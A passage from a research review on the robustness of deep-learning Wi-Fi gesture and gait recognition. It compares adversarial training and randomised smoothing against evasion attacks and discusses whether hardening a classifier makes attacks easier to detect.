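Gopalakrishnan and Hailes note that earlier work on the robustness of Wi-Fi sensing often covers only particular models or families of attack. *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a broader scope than SecureSense. Yin, Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing on a classifier of 276 sign-language signs.

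The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −33 dB, which means the perturbation's amplitude was about 2% of the signal's. The original paper gives PSR as a ratio of powers, so the same perturbation appears there as 0.0005. An attack counted as a success if it produced any wrong label.

| Training | Accuracy on clean data | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
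|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.6% | 61–64% | Up to 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial, using FGSM | 93.1% | 6% | 14.8% | 74.9% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 86.7% | 8% | 13.6% | 45.6% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 7% | 29.1% | 13.8% |

Adversarial training worked well against FGSM and PGD, which resemble the attacks used in training, but much less well against DeepFool. A manufacturer who tested only the first two would badly overestimate the protection. Randomised smoothing protected more evenly against the three attacks and did not reduce accuracy on clean data. It also trained much faster than adversarial training, taking 4 seconds per pass through the data instead of 35 to 47.

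With smoothing, Yin and colleagues could mathematically guarantee the correct label for 70.1% of test samples, but only against perturbations of up to −43 dB. The attacks in the table have ten times as much energy, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Developers also can't simply train against stronger attacks. When the researchers increased the energy of the PGD perturbations used in training by a factor of five, accuracy on clean data fell from 86.7% to 0.22%, slightly worse than random guessing among the 276 signs.

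Both defences also cut the success of universal perturbations computed in another room, from as much as 94.8% to around 2%. The attacker computed these on an ordinary model rather than a hardened one, so an attacker who expected the defence might do better. Yin and colleagues describe their perturbations as undetectable because the PSR is low, but they didn't test them against a detector.

### Does hardening make attacks easier to detect?

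Frederickson and colleagues argued that a more robust model forces the attacker to make a bigger change, which is easier to detect. The sensing studies support the first half of this argument, at least for simple attacks. In SecureSense's gait test, a change of 0.05 per reading lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy to 65.0%. The hardened classifier's accuracy fell to a similar level, 62.6%, only when the change reached 0.30, six times as large. Yin and colleagues' results show that hardening can increase the required change by much less when the developer didn't train against the attack being used.

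Hardening a classifier helps detection most when the attacker's original perturbation is already close to being detectable. If hardening forces the attacker to double a perturbation from 2σ to 4σ, the chance of detecting it in one window rises from 37% to 95%, by the Gaussian detection formula with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Doubling it from 0.5σ to 1σ raises the chance only from 3% to 9%.

A second theorem by Tramèr gives the argument some support without relying on Gaussian noise. If a classifier gives the right label to everything within ε/2 of a clean input, it can be turned into a detector that withstands changes of up to ε. The detector searches within ε/2 of the input it receives and rejects that input if it finds a point with a different label. An attacked input that gets a wrong label always fails this test, because the point halfway between it and the clean input still gets the correct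 label.

This detector also rejects clean inputs that lie too close to a boundary, so it can raise many false alarms. For example, a detector based on the guarantee of Yin and colleagues' smoothed classifier would withstand perturbations of up to −37 dB, twice the guaranteed length, for the 70.1% of samples that the guarantee covers. It would reject or mislabel the other 29.9% even without an attack. If two-second windows in a home behaved like those samples, it would reject or mislabel about 13,000 windows a day.

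Hardening a classifier could weaken some detectors. NoiFi works because the classifier reacts much more strongly to a well-aimed perturbation than to a shuffled one. Training the classifier to ignore well-aimed perturbations may shrink that difference. An attacker would then need a bigger perturbation to fool the classifier, but NoiFi might also need a bigger one to detect the attack.

None of these sensing studies measures both effects. Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues hardened their classifiers but ran no detector, while Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi only on unhardened classifiers. A direct test would attack the same recogniser before and after hardening, and find the smallest perturbation that achieves the same attack success for each version. It would then run one detector on both sets of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, with an attacker who knows about the hardening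 and the detector.
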